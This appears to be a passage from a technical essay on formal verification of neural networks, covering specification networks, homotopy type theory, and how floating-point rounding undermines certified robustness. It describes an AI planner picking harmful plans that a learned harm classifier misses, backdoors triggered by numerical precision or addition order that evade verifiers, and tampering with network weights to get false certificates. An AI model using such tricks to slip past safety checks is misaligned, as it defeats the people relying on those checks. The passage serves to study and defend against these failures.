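In the language of *Vehicle*, the tool used for the proof about a neural car controller, networks are uninterpreted in the logical sense. A specification declares a network as an abstract symbol and states the property it should have. The proof about the car relies only on that property of the network, so developers who retrain the network have to repeat the solver's check but not the rest of the proof. The uninterpreted symbol causes no trouble because the proof's only premise about it is a mathematical claim that a program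 can verify.

The important premise about H is that it gives every harmful effect a score of at least 0.5. No solver can verify this, because stating it formally would require a definition of "harmful", which H was supposed to make unnecessary. The theorem by itself guarantees only that, in the world model, no approved action has an effect that H would flag.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) shows how such theorems can work in practice. It proposes "specification networks", highly specialised networks that stand in for properties nobody can easily write as formulas, and reduces claims about them to problems that existing network verifiers can handle. Suppose that S is such a network, trained to recognise stop signs, and B is a car's braking controller. The claim to verify is that for every image x,

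if S(x) > 0.5, then B(x) > 0.5.

If this holds, the car brakes whenever S recognises a sign. The theorem doesn't guarantee braking when snow covers a sign and S misses it, but it does guarantee braking when S mistakes a red balloon for a sign. The claim also covers images that no camera would produce. If S classifies some pattern of random static as a stop sign and the controller doesn't brake for it, the verifier will report a counterexample. This resembles the spurious counterexample in which multiplication became subtraction, except that here the function is exactly right and the inputs are unrealistic.

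Developers can estimate how often S misses real signs by testing it on photographs. They should not use photographs similar to the ones they trained both networks on, since S and B may fail on the same signs. If neither has learned to recognise snow-covered signs, the car will drive past them and still satisfy its specification.

An error rate from such tests can also be badly misleading when an AI system searches for plans that satisfy the specification. Suppose that H misses one harmful effect in 1,000 and never raises a false alarm. An AI planner considers a million plans, of which 10,000 are harmful. H accepts 10 of the harmful plans and all 990,000 harmless ones. If the planner picked an accepted plan at random, the chance of harm would be about one in 99,000. But if the harmful plans are the fastest, because they skip precautions, and the planner picks the fastest plan that H accepts,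 it will always choose a harmful one. The proof that the chosen plan satisfies the specification is correct in both cases. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a specification may need to be very accurate if the system that has to satisfy it is good at planning.

Training data can leave the meaning of a predicate open, much as axioms can. Some developers use human behaviour or judgements to learn a reward function, which scores outcomes by how much people want them. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, most sources of data would not determine a unique reward function, even with infinite data. In the warehouse, the obvious source of labels for H is the accident log. The bruised arm from action b is missing from the log, so it would be labelled as no harm. A network that learned to recognise only logged injuries would match the labels perfectly, while one that learned to recognise all injuries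 would appear to make mistakes.

Quigley and Maynard suggest measuring a symbol's grounding in several ways instead of asking whether it is grounded or not. For a robot that hears "pick up the red mug to the left of the bowl", they would test whether it still finds the right mug in unfamiliar kitchens, under different lighting and when the request is reworded, and whether it can handle "behind the bowl" if it has learned the words separately. They would also ask whether its internal states came about because they help with such tasks. They count accuracy on a fixed set of examples as only one of these measurements, since a system can score well on it and fail when conditions change.

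The most informative test of H would use injuries that the log missed, and plans that an AI system had produced while trying to get past H. For example, the developers could compare H's scores with hospital records. If a hospital treated 40 warehouse workers last year and H flags only 30 of those accidents, a proof that no approved action triggers H does not rule out accidents like the other ten.

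## What homotopy type theory adds

In the warehouse example, swapping the quiet shift and the broken arm throughout the interpretation did not change any sentence's truth value. Homotopy type theory, a version of dependent type theory, builds such swaps into its logic. If two structures match part for part, the theory treats them as equal, and every theorem about one holds for the other. This saves work when engineers have two representations of the same data, but it limits what a proof can establish about the world.

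### Proofs of equality as paths

In type theory a proposition is a type, so the statement a = b is also a type, called an identity type. Its elements are the proofs that a equals b. Every a has a standard proof of a = a, called refl. To prove a claim about every a, every b and every proof p of a = b, it is enough to prove it when b is a and p is refl. This rule, called path induction, justifies replacing equals by equals, because it allows us to derive a proof of P(b) from a proof of a = b and a proof of P(a). Type theorists call that step transport.

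In Lean, an identity type has at most one element, since Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. Agwu (2025), in *A Model of Type Theory in Groupoid Assemblies*, recounts that Martin Hofmann and Thomas Streicher showed in 1996 that path induction does not imply this, using a model of type theory in which things can be equal in more than one way.

Homotopy type theory uses this freedom to read each type as a space. Elements are points, a proof of a = b is a path from a to b, and a proof that two paths are equal is a continuous deformation of one into the other. On a circle, a path that starts at a and goes round once can't be deformed into a path that stays at a, so a = a has more than one element. Path induction doesn't rule this out because it applies to paths with a free end. Such a path can always be shrunk back to its starting point, but a loop round a hole can't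 because both its ends are fixed. *Univalence and Ontic Structuralism* (Chen, 2024) explains that the theory takes points, paths and deformations as basic instead of constructing them from sets. Numbers, lists and most other everyday data have no nontrivial paths and behave as usual.

### The univalence axiom

Types themselves belong to larger types, called universes, so A = B is an identity type too. The mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky, who became interested in new foundations after finding mistakes in papers on his own prize-winning subject, proposed an axiom that says what its elements are:

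(A = B) ≃ (A ≃ B).

The sign ≃ stands for equivalence, which for ordinary data means a pair of functions between A and B, one in each direction, that undo each other. The univalence axiom turns each equivalence into a path from A to B, and transport along that path applies the equivalence. For example, Bool, the type with elements true and false, has two equivalences with itself. One leaves both elements alone, and the other, `not`, swaps them. The type Bool = Bool therefore has exactly two elements.

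Data usually come with operations, and an equivalence that respects the operations is called an isomorphism. The clock with two hours, on which 1 + 1 = 0, is isomorphic to the numbers 1 and −1 under multiplication. The function f with f(0) = 1 and f(1) = −1 matches them, since f(x + y) = f(x) × f(y) for every x and y. Univalence implies that isomorphic structures are equal, a result called the structure identity principle. Any theorem about the structure of the clock is therefore also a theorem about 1 and −1 under multiplication. According to nLab, every property that the theory can express is invariant under equivalence.

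Two structures can be equal in more than one way. Agwu's example is a pair of groups with three elements each, {e, x, x⁻¹} and {e, y, y⁻¹}. An isomorphism can send x to y or to y⁻¹, so there are two proofs that the groups are equal.

### Moving a proof from one representation to another

*Theorem prover Arend* (Part, Isaev and Sinchuk, 2026) illustrates the practical gain with whole numbers. A proof assistant usually defines them in unary form, as zero, the successor of zero, the successor of that, and so on. This makes induction easy but computation slow. Computing with binary numbers is fast, but even simple facts about them are awkward to prove because the proofs must track carrying.

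Suppose an engineer wants to prove that x + y = y + x for binary numbers. With univalence, this takes three steps:

1. Define a function e that converts binary numbers to unary ones, and show that it is an equivalence.
2. Prove that e(x + y) = e(x) + e(y), with binary addition on the left and unary addition on the right.
3. Conclude that the two types, together with their additions, are equal, and transport the short unary proof to binary numbers.

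Step 2 deals with the carrying once and for all. Every other theorem about unary addition then transfers without further work.

The engineer could have proved x + y = y + x without univalence, by showing that e(x + y) = e(x) + e(y) = e(y) + e(x) = e(y + x) and then converting back. But somebody has to construct such a translation for each new theorem, and it can be long if the theorem is complicated. Part and colleagues note that even plain type theory can never prove a property of one type and disprove the same property of an isomorphic type. Univalence therefore mainly provides a uniform method for transferring proofs that people could already transfer case by case.

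Transporting a program instead of a theorem can produce a slow program, because the new one may convert its input, run the old program and convert the result back. The two representations also have to be equivalent, and in programming they often aren't. For example, a program can store a queue as one list, or as a pair of lists, adding items to one and removing them from the other. Many different pairs then represent the same queue. *Internalizing Representation Independence with Univalence* (Angiuli, Cavallo and colleagues, 2020) handles such cases by first treating versions that represent the same thing as equal, which makes the two types equivalent.

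Univalence also can't help with conversions that lose information. Gratzer, Weinberger and Buchholtz (2024), in *Directed univalence in simplicial homotopy type theory*, give the example of a numerical algorithm that works in any number system with addition, subtraction and multiplication. Whether its output is odd or even depends only on whether its inputs are odd or even. This follows from the one-way conversion that replaces each integer by its remainder after division by 2. Their theory covers such conversions, but in 2024 no proof assistant could fully support it. For neural networks, the relevant one-way conversion is rounding. Many real numbers round to the same 32-bit number, so univalence can't turn a theorem about a network with exact arithmetic into one about the network that a computer runs.

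### Making univalence compute

Agda and Rocq users can add univalence as an axiom, but then some programs stop before reaching a value. For example, transporting `true` along the path that univalence gives for `not` should produce `false`. The proof assistant has no rule for computing with the axiom, so it returns the expression unevaluated.

*Cubical Type Theory* (Cohen, Coquand and colleagues, 2016) solved this problem with a theory in which univalence is a theorem. A path from a to b is a function p on an interval, with p(0) = a and p(1) = b. This makes some proofs very short. Suppose f and g give equal results for every input x, so each x has a path pₓ from f(x) to g(x). Then the function that sends i to the function x ↦ pₓ(i) is a path from f to g, so f and g are equal. To prove univalence, the theory uses an equivalence between types A and B to construct a type that varies along the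 interval, starting as A and ending as B. The theory also has rules for computing transport along this path.

Cubical Agda, an extension of Agda, implements a theory of this kind. In *Modest Sets Are Equivalent to PERs*, Chhabra (2024) points out that it can run his proofs as programs, which ordinary Agda with an added axiom could not do. It is in active use, for example in *The Leibniz adjunction in homotopy type theory* (January 2026), which formalizes all its results in Cubical Agda.

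Arend, which JetBrains Research has been developing since 2015, has a simpler theory. Univalence is a built-in axiom with a few computation rules, and Part and colleagues tested what these rules can compute. They assigned the integers to a point on a circle and "add one" to a trip round it. Transporting 0 round the circle gives 1, and transporting that 1 round again gives 2. But if they first join the two trips into one path and transport 0 along it, Arend 1.12 can't finish the computation. A user can still prove in one line that the answer is 2. The developers say they have seen little need for more computation rules in practical work. Arend's library contains all the results about spaces from the standard textbook on homotopy type theory, some of them formalised with AI assistance. Coding agents such as Claude Code can call Arend's checker from the command line.

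Univalence is inconsistent with Lean's logic. It would give one proof of Bool = Bool from `not` and another from the identity function. Transporting true along the first would give false, and along the second would give true. But in Lean all proofs of Bool = Bool are equal, so the two results would have to be equal, and true would equal false.

Part and colleagues point to a different reason, Lean's strong axiom of choice, which picks an element from every non-empty type. Under univalence, a rule that works for all types has to respect every path between them, including the path from Bool to itself that swaps its two elements. The swap would have to leave the element picked from Bool unchanged, but it moves both elements. Removing the axiom from Lean would not resolve the conflict with univalence, because the first argument doesn't use it.

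This incompatibility matters more now that AI writes so many proofs. In September 2026, Anthropic released a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude agents had produced. The following month, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts, with about 42 per cent of the main results formalised in Lean. Anyone who chooses a univalent proof assistant can't directly use these proofs or the tools built around Lean.

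### How close this comes to machine learning

Nobody seems to have certified a learned agent in homotopy type theory, and verifying neural networks doesn't obviously require it. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) defines a standard language for the properties that network verifiers check, and its formalisation uses ordinary Agda.

The most thorough work on learning itself is Ambridge's doctoral thesis, *Exact Real Search* (2023), which is about fitting models to data with exact real numbers. *Exact Real Search* represents a number between −1 and 1 as an endless sequence of the digits −1, 0 and 1, where the nth digit is multiplied by 1/2ⁿ and the results are added. For example, the sequence 1, −1, 0, 0, … represents ½ − ¼ = ¼. A program can calculate as many digits as it needs, so there are no rounding errors.

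Finding the lowest value of a function then becomes harder in one respect, because a program can't always tell which of two endless sequences comes first. Two sequences that agree on the first million digits might differ at the next one or never. Ambridge therefore defines an approximate order ≤<sup>ε</sup>, which on such sequences compares only the first ε digits. A program can always decide this order, and sequences that agree on those digits count as equivalent. An exact global minimum of f is an input x₀ for which f(x₀) ≤ f(x) for every x, while an approximate one only has to satisfy f(x₀) ≤<sup>ε</sup> f(x) for every x.

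The thesis proves a convergence theorem for this kind of optimisation. The functions must be uniformly continuous, which means that for any ε, a fixed number of input digits determines the first ε digits of the output. A search therefore only has to compare finitely many inputs. Three more theorems concern regression, which means finding parameters that make a model function fit reference data. All the proofs are constructive, so they also provide algorithms that Agda can run. The thesis does not verify the order on these digit sequences, which is part of their link to ordinary numbers. Ambridge leaves that for future work.

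This is still far from a trained network. With ten digits, a parameter has 2,047 possible values, so a search through all combinations of ten parameters would try about 10<sup>33</sup>. Even the smallest networks in the 2026 verification competition have about 1,000 parameters. Ambridge also tried branch and bound, which can discard many combinations at once, but in Java rather than Agda. Developers train real networks by gradient descent, which needs far less computation but doesn't guarantee the best fit. Even a perfect fit to the data would not show that a system behaves safely on other inputs.

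Sargsyan (2026), in *Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types*, comes closer to trained networks. The task is to draw a curve from a word such as "abba", where each letter stands for a loop round one of two circles. A small network draws the loop for each letter, and ordinary code joins the loops. A Cubical Agda proof shows that

D(w₁w₂) = D(w₁) followed by D(w₂)

for all words w₁ and w₂ and all values of the weights, where D(w) is the drawing for the word w. Like the speed limit on the self-driving car, the theorem holds for any network because the code around the networks enforces it. The proof is an induction on the first word, which Lean could handle equally well.

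After training on words of one or two letters, the design drew every segment of ten-letter words on the correct circle, while a transformer did so for 14 per cent of segments. But the design's average error per segment rose from 0.002 for two-letter words to 0.054 for ten-letter words, although the theory predicts a constant error. This may be because the program reduces every finished drawing to 64 points, a step that the theorem leaves out. The theorem also does not show that any loop has the right shape.

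Other work in Cubical Agda could eventually help with world models. Suppose half of all shelves are overloaded, and an overloaded shelf always makes a warning light come on and always injures somebody, while neither happens otherwise. An injury is certain if a robot sees the light on, but the chance is still one half if the robot switches the light on itself. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (Sargsyan, 2026) proves that the two probabilities differ in an example with this structure. It also shows that a formal device proposed for describing interventions represents both cases the same way, because it records only that the light is on. The two cases differ in their causal mechanisms, so a safety specification for such a robot would have to include those mechanisms.

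### Which element means "safe"

Suppose the controller of a water tank sends an alarm panel a signal with two possible values, one of which means "safe". The engineers model the signal as a marked type (X, x), a type X with one chosen element x. They could use (Bool, true) or (Bool, false).

The equivalence `not` takes true, the marked element of the first structure, to false, the marked element of the second. By the structure identity principle,

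(Bool, true) = (Bool, false).

This means that the two marked types have the same structure, since each has one marked element and one other, even though true and false are still different elements.

Let P be any property of marked types. If the engineers prove P(Bool, true), transport gives them a proof of P(Bool, false), so no such property can hold only when the marked element is true. The property "x = true" can't be stated for every marked type (X, x), because x may not belong to Bool. "Some equivalence between X and Bool takes x to true" can be stated, but it holds for (Bool, true) by the identity equivalence and for (Bool, false) by the swap. A theorem about the marked structure therefore can't determine which value stands for "safe" on the wire.

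The engineers can add more structure, such as a function f that gives the signal sent at each temperature t. Their theorem might now be

f(t) = x exactly when t < 50.

Suppose the theorem holds for (Bool, true, f). The swap matches that structure with (Bool, false, `not` ∘ f), in which both the mark and the function are reversed, so the theorem holds there too. It fails for (Bool, false, f), where only the mark has changed. The theorem thus ties the safe signal to numbers below 50, whichever encoding the engineers use. But t is only a number, and the thermometer connects it to the water.

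A Lean theorem about all marked types also covers both encodings, so this limitation exists without univalence. Univalence adds a proof inside the theory that no property of marked types can distinguish the two encodings.

It can also prevent a real mistake. Suppose the controller's designers use true for "safe" and the panel's designers use false. To connect the two designs in homotopy type theory, an engineer needs a path from (Bool, true) to (Bool, false). The only one comes from `not`, so transport along it reverses the signal, as it should. But if an electrician joins the wires directly, nothing reverses the signal, and the panel will show "safe" when the water is scalding, even though both teams' proofs remain valid.

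### Whether structure is all there is

Some philosophers think that a description of structure leaves nothing out. Chen defends ontic structuralism, roughly the view that objects have no identity beyond their place in a structure, and argues that univalence gives this view the rigorous logic it lacked. In Chen's version, all isomorphic structures are fundamentally identical, and swapping the objects that fill a structure's places changes only the notation.

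The main test case is general relativity, which describes spacetime as a collection of points with a field on them. Smoothly rearranging the points and moving the field along with them gives another model of the theory. If the two models described different possible worlds, the theory could not predict which one would occur. Univalence makes the models equal, which seems to remove the problem. Critics of similar solutions, including Trevor Teitel, Oliver Pooley and James Read, object that the puzzle concerns possible worlds, not mathematical models. Chen answers by extending structuralism from mathematics to physical things, and acknowledges that there is no agreement on how univalent foundations should serve as a basis for science.

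This view is plausible for points of spacetime, because if every point takes over all the relations of another, it is hard to say what has changed. But even if Chen is right, it doesn't help the engineers with their alarm. "Safe" and "dangerous" have very different places in the structure of the whole world, because one goes with comfortable baths and the other with burns. A structuralist can therefore agree that confusing them would be a disaster. But the engineers' specification describes only a tiny part of that structure, a marked type and perhaps a function. Many things in the world fit that description, so Newman's objection to Russell still applies.

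A more detailed specification would exclude more of the wrong candidates, and univalence would still ensure that nothing depended on the choice of encoding. Someone would then have to check whether this particular tank and panel fit the description. For the alarm, the engineers can do this in a few minutes by heating the water past 50 degrees, as measured by a second thermometer, and seeing what the panel shows.

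## Whether the proof describes the network that runs

Most theorems about neural networks treat weights and inputs as real numbers, but computers usually run networks in float32, a format that keeps 24 binary digits of each number. Float32 can represent every whole number up to 2<sup>24</sup> = 16,777,216, but only the even ones just above that. The sum 1 + 2<sup>24</sup> falls halfway between two representable numbers and rounds down to 2<sup>24</sup>. Therefore

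(1 + 2<sup>24</sup>) − 2<sup>24</sup>

is 1 in the real numbers and 0 in float32.

Suppose somebody calls this quantity d and adds a term to the water heater's policy:

policy x = max(0, 60 − x) + 40·(1 − d).

Over the real numbers, d is 1 and the new term is 0, so a proof assistant will still accept a proof that the power never exceeds 80 per cent. On a float32 controller, d is 0 and the heater gets an extra 40 per cent, so at a reading of 10 degrees the setting is 90 per cent, above the proven limit. The policy is still a small neural network, since a unit with a constant input of 1 can compute d. A developer who tries it on a laptop in float64 will see nothing wrong, because d is 1 there too.

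### Pictures at the edge

Rounding errors in ordinary networks are far smaller, but they can still make a verifier's claim false. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, demonstrated this with MIPVerify, a verifier meant to either prove robustness or find a counterexample. They darkened a picture until MIPVerify could only just prove that small changes would not alter its label. Among the versions of the picture within the permitted changes, they then took the one closest to being mislabelled and altered its pixels by tiny random amounts until rounding errors made the network mislabel it.

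PyTorch has several ways of computing a convolution, the operation that slides a small filter across an image, and each rounds differently. Jia and Rinard tried five of them on 32 images of digits and 32 photographs, and found a false claim in 82 of the 320 cases. The fastest algorithm, which also has the largest rounding errors, accounted for 32 of these.

CROWN did better. It proved 29 of the 32 original digits robust but none of the darkened ones, so it produced no false proofs for them. It overestimates how much a network's outputs can vary, and this left room for rounding errors. Jia and Rinard could make it produce a false proof only by choosing the network's weights themselves. Their result therefore left open whether such a method is safe in practice as long as nobody tampers with the network.

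### A verified certifier and its false certificates

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested this on a certifier he had helped write. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) had implemented the certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved the program correct in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*.

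The certifier relies on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a quantity can change. Let m be the lead of the winning label's score over a rival's, and let L be the most that this lead can change per unit of distance between two inputs. The label cannot change within a distance ε of the input if, for every rival,

m > L·ε.

If the lead is 2, L is 5 and ε is 0.3, the lead can fall by at most 1.5, so the certifier accepts. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and brightness runs from 0 to 1. A distance of 0.3 allows one pixel to change by 0.3, or all 784 pixels of a digit to change by about 0.01 each.

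The program calculates a value of L for each pair of labels from the network's weights. It does this once per network and can then check any number of images quickly. It uses exact fractions, so its own arithmetic involves no rounding. However, as Tobler and colleagues pointed out, its proof assumes that the network also runs in exact real-number arithmetic.

That assumption matters because rounding can make an output jump. Over the real numbers, the function (x + 2<sup>24</sup>) − 2<sup>24</sup> is just x, with a Lipschitz constant of 1. In float32 it gives 0 when x is 1, and 2 when x is the next number up, about 0.0000001 larger. A constant that covered this jump would have to be about 17 million, and a certifier using it would accept almost nothing.

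Murray looked for false certificates on the three networks that Tobler and colleagues had used. The networks have 8 to 12 hidden layers and classify handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). He first searched along the line between a test image and a nearby image with a different label for two points that rounding put on opposite sides of the boundary, even though the certifier had accepted one of them. He stopped after finding 30 such pairs for each network. The distances were tiny, from about 4 × 10<sup>−8</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup>. With 16-bit arithmetic they rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009, and with 64-bit arithmetic they fell to 5 × 10<sup>−15</sup> or less.

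These pairs refute the claim that the certificates are always sound, but a user would care more about real images and the usual distances. For every test image that the certifier accepted, Murray searched for another image within the standard distance that the network would label differently. He allowed only images with the usual 256 brightness levels, and he found none. The certified images usually pass by a wide margin, and the rounding errors of a normally trained float32 network are too small to exceed it.

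He then gave an adversary control of the weights. In the digit network, he added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer and gave the output layer biases that cancel the addition. Over the real numbers this changes almost nothing, and biases have no effect on L. But float32 numbers close to a million are 1/16 apart, so a hidden value of 0.3 becomes 1,000,000.3125. The output layer adds more rounding errors when it multiplies and sums these numbers, and subtracting the million afterwards does not remove them. The rounding errors grow about a million-fold, while the certifier's calculation stays nearly the same.

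| Network | Standard distance | Test images certified, of 10,000 | False certificates found | False certificates found after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.3 | 9,574 | 0 | 24 (0.25%) |
| Clothing | 0.25 | 8,365 | 0 | 204 (2.5%) |
| Photographs | 0.141 | 4,612 | 0 | 370 (7.9%) |

The percentages are shares of the certificates issued for the tampered networks. The true shares may be higher, because the search can miss counterexamples. Ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal the tampering. The digit network's accuracy fell from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the other two lost less than two percentage points.

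This is fairly reassuring for a developer who trains a float32 network honestly, but much less so for anyone who accepts a stranger's network because it comes with a certificate, or who worries that an AI system might tamper with its successor's weights.

### What a sound certificate costs

Murray repaired the check by subtracting two allowances for rounding. Let m̂ be the lead that the float32 network actually computes for the image x. Let E₁ be the most by which rounding can change the lead at x, and E₂ the most by which it can do so at any input within the distance ε. The new condition is

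m̂ − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

The argument goes from the float32 network to the ideal one and back. The ideal lead at x is at least m̂ − E₁. At any nearby input x′ it is at most L·ε lower, since the Lipschitz limit does hold for the ideal network. The lead that the float32 network computes at x′ is at most E₂ lower still. If m̂ − E₁ − L·ε − E₂ is positive, the label stays the same. In the example with a lead of 2, allowances of 0.1 each leave a margin of 0.3, but allowances of 0.3 each would prevent certification.

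The method calculates the allowances by carrying a limit on the error from layer to layer, much as the crosscoder method does. Here each layer adds rounding error, which grows with the size of the numbers the layer handles. The method also checks at each layer that no number gets too large for the format. In the tampered networks, the added millions make the rounding error so large that the new certifier accepts nothing at the standard distances. It also rejects every false certificate from the earlier searches.

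However, the new check rejects some images that the old one accepted. Murray measured this on the three original networks and on new ones for particle-physics data (HIGGS) and handwritten letters and digits (EMNIST). Developers can reduce these rejections before deployment by also running the network in float64, measuring how far the float32 values drift, and using the measurements in place of some worst-case estimates.

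| Network | Certified, ignoring the network's rounding | Certified for float32 | With float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS, 1,024 units per layer | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

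The loss is largest on CIFAR-10 because the rounding allowance grows with the overall size of the input, and a colour photograph is large compared with the small distance that the certificate covers. The network's size is not the cause, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses little more than one percentage point.

Each check takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds on a laptop. ERAN, an older verifier that can also account for float32 rounding, took longer on a graphics processor (GPU). In its float32 setting, it verified at most 0.02 per cent of the images for four of the five image networks. Murray's method certifies nothing with 16-bit arithmetic, which is a serious limit because developers usually run language models in formats of 16 bits or fewer. Many chips add up 16-bit products in float32, which reduces the error, but the theory does not yet cover this.

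Murray proved the theory in Rocq with substantial help from Claude Code and ChatGPT, and checked the definitions, axioms and main theorems himself. The new theorem assumes the right arithmetic, unlike the theorem behind Tobler and colleagues' verified program, but the program that issues the new certificates is still about 2,000 lines of unverified Python.

Which arithmetic is right also depends on the software. TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, replaces extremely small float32 results with zero, contrary to the usual standard. Murray found no supported way to turn this off, so he ran his networks with different software. He worked out how to extend the theory to TensorFlow's behaviour with only slightly larger allowances, but has not proved the extension in Rocq.

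### The order of addition

Because float32 rounds after each step, the order in which a computer adds numbers can also change the result. For example,

1 + 1 + 2<sup>24</sup> − 2<sup>24</sup>

is 2 when added from left to right. If the computer starts with 2<sup>24</sup>, each 1 disappears as it is added, and the result is 0. GPUs split long sums among many small processors, and the order can depend on the chip, the library, the number of inputs processed together, and sometimes on chance.

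Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that an attacker can exploit this. They took a digit classifier and inserted units that compute sums like these. A hidden mechanism (a backdoor) changes the network's labels when the sum has one value and leaves them alone when it has another. One of their networks was right on 98.11 per cent of test images in 64-bit arithmetic and on 0.11 per cent in 32-bit. Another, running in PyTorch on a GPU, was right on 0.11 per cent when it received one image at a time and on 98.11 per cent when it received ten at a time.

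They then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, counting a configuration as successful only if it certified none of the first 100 test images. All ten missed a backdoor that depended on numerical precision. Six missed a second, which depended on the order of addition and had been active in one of the eight environments tried. All ten missed a third, which needs an order of addition so rare that the backdoor was never active in those environments.

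Some of these verifiers account for rounding by calculating with intervals. They round the lower end down and the upper end up, so the interval always contains the exact real result. But when a verifier adds the sum above from left to right, every step is exact, so the interval is just [2, 2] and excludes the 0 that another computer may produce. Verifying in exact arithmetic would not help either, because it describes the ideal network even more faithfully. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order for a long sum is computationally intractable in general. They expect that sound verifiers will have to make strong assumptions about the computer, such as a fixed order of addition that the verifier can copy.

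Murray's allowances suggest a way around this, because they limit the total rounding error of a sum whatever the order of addition. For the four numbers above, the limit is about 8, which easily covers a result of 0. The Rocq proof treats only one order, but the underlying inequality is a standard result that holds for all of them. It still does not cover products computed by a different method, such as the fast convolution algorithm in PyTorch.

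### Exports, padding and masks

Mistakes in moving a network from one program to another can change the function altogether, even without an attacker, whereas rounding usually changes a number slightly. George and colleagues describe several such mistakes in their work on TorchLean, besides the misplaced bias mentioned earlier.

Some export tools use tracing, which runs the network once and records the operations. Suppose a network brightens dark photographs before classifying them. If the developer traces it with a bright photograph, the exported file may contain no brightening step. A verifier could then correctly prove that the exported network recognises a certain dark photograph despite small changes to it, while the deployed network, which brightens the photograph first, does not. The ONNX file format also has numbered versions of its operations, so a file's meaning depends partly on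 which version the software reading it uses.

Padding can cause a similar mismatch. At the edge of an image, a convolution needs pixels that don't exist. One program may fill them with zeros, while another may repeat the nearest real pixels. Both outputs are the same size, so the mismatch doesn't cause a crash.

In a language model, a mask hides later words while the network processes earlier ones. If the mask is off by one position, the network can have access to the word it is supposed to predict. Its training scores will look excellent, but that word won't be available when somebody uses the model. A theorem about the network with the correct mask would not reveal the error in the program.

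Two formulas can also be equal over the real numbers even though only one of them works on a computer. Many networks compute log(e<sup>a</sup> + e<sup>b</sup>). If a is 100 and b is 99, the answer is about 100.31, but e<sup>100</sup> is too large for float32, so the direct calculation gives infinity. Programmers avoid this by computing 100 + log(1 + e<sup>−1</sup>) instead, but a proof over the real numbers applies equally to both versions.

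Developers can catch many of these mistakes by running both versions of a network on the same few thousand inputs and comparing the outputs. This works well for accidental mistakes, because a wrong mask or padding rule affects many inputs. It offers little protection against the backdoors of Szász and colleagues, because a network with such a backdoor gives normal answers until it runs on the kind of computer that triggers it.

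### One definition, several kinds of trust

TorchLean removes some of these breaks by making training, execution and verification refer to the same graph. For example, its mathematical definition of attention includes the mask, so a user can state and check that later words never affect earlier outputs. How much this guarantees about a running network depends on which links between the graph and the computer have been proved.

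| Claim | What supports it in TorchLean |
|---|---|
| The derivatives used in training are correct over the real numbers | Lean proof, for operations whose own derivative rules are proved |
| A bit-by-bit model of Float32 does basic arithmetic by computing the real result and rounding it | Lean proof, unless a number overflows or is undefined |
| A solver's bounds agree with recomputed ones | A checking program written in Lean |
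| An imported ONNX file matches the graph | A Python conversion script, which users have to trust |
| High-precision bounds on functions such as exp and tanh are correct | Arb, an outside library, which users have to trust |
| The computer's own float32 arithmetic matches the bit-by-bit model | An assumption |
| GPU programs compute the operations in the graph | An assumption, which tests can support |

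The last two matter most for deployment. TorchLean's *GPU and CUDA Boundaries* warns that Lean does not look inside compiled programs written in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming GPUs. *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, the current description of TorchLean, says that LibTorch, the library underneath PyTorch, computes the values and local derivatives on the GPU, outside the Lean proofs. A network that runs this way therefore depends on much the same unverified code as one written in PyTorch.

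In TorchLean, George and colleagues prove that FlashAttention, a fast method of computing attention in small blocks, equals ordinary attention. But their definition of FlashAttention ignores the blocks. In the simplified code that they print, FlashAttention is defined as ordinary attention, and the proof is the single word `rfl`, which in Lean proves that two sides of an equation are the same by definition. The theorem lets a user replace one symbol with the other in a proof. It provides no evidence that a CUDA program that works in blocks on a GPU gives the right result, as the paper plainly states.

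The smaller project *Lean 4 → MLIR → GPU* has a boundary in nearly the same place. Lean derives a network's gradients and checks them over the real numbers, and then a trusted translator turns the graph into GPU code.

George and colleagues recommend writing the missing link into the theorem as an assumption. A theorem about deployment would then begin "if this computer's addition, multiplication and ReLU match the model", with the rounding rule, order of addition and library settings spelled out. This makes the remaining work more manageable, because millions of networks use the same few dozen operations, and engineers can test each one thoroughly or eventually verify it. Most current results don't do this. Even TorchLean's checks on digit classifiers ran in 64-bit arithmetic, in which the altered heater policy would have looked safe.

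Another option is to change the network to fit the proof. Whole-number addition gives the same result in any order, as long as the numbers don't get too large. Jia and Rinard suggest a version of this for existing floating-point hardware. If every weight and every intermediate value is a multiple of some fixed step, the exact result of each layer is too, and the program can remove small errors by rounding to the nearest multiple. For example, if results come in steps of 0.01 and errors are at most 0.004, a computed value of 0.3738 means the exact result must be 0.37. Every implementation within that error limit then computes the same function, and a theorem about the function applies to all of them.

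Coarser numbers may reduce accuracy, and Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that researchers had done much less work on training and verifying such networks than ordinary ones. For a small safety-critical controller, these drawbacks seem worth accepting. Its engineers would still have to assume that the chip adds correctly and that its memory keeps the weights unchanged, though a Rowhammer attack could alter them.

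## Whether the formal statement says what was meant, and whether the checker can be trusted

People who prove a theorem by hand spend so long with its statement that they often notice any mistake in it. When an AI system writes both the statement and the proof, perhaps nobody looks closely at either. A user then has to trust that the formal statement matches what somebody meant, and that the checker accepts only valid proofs.

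### True for the wrong reason

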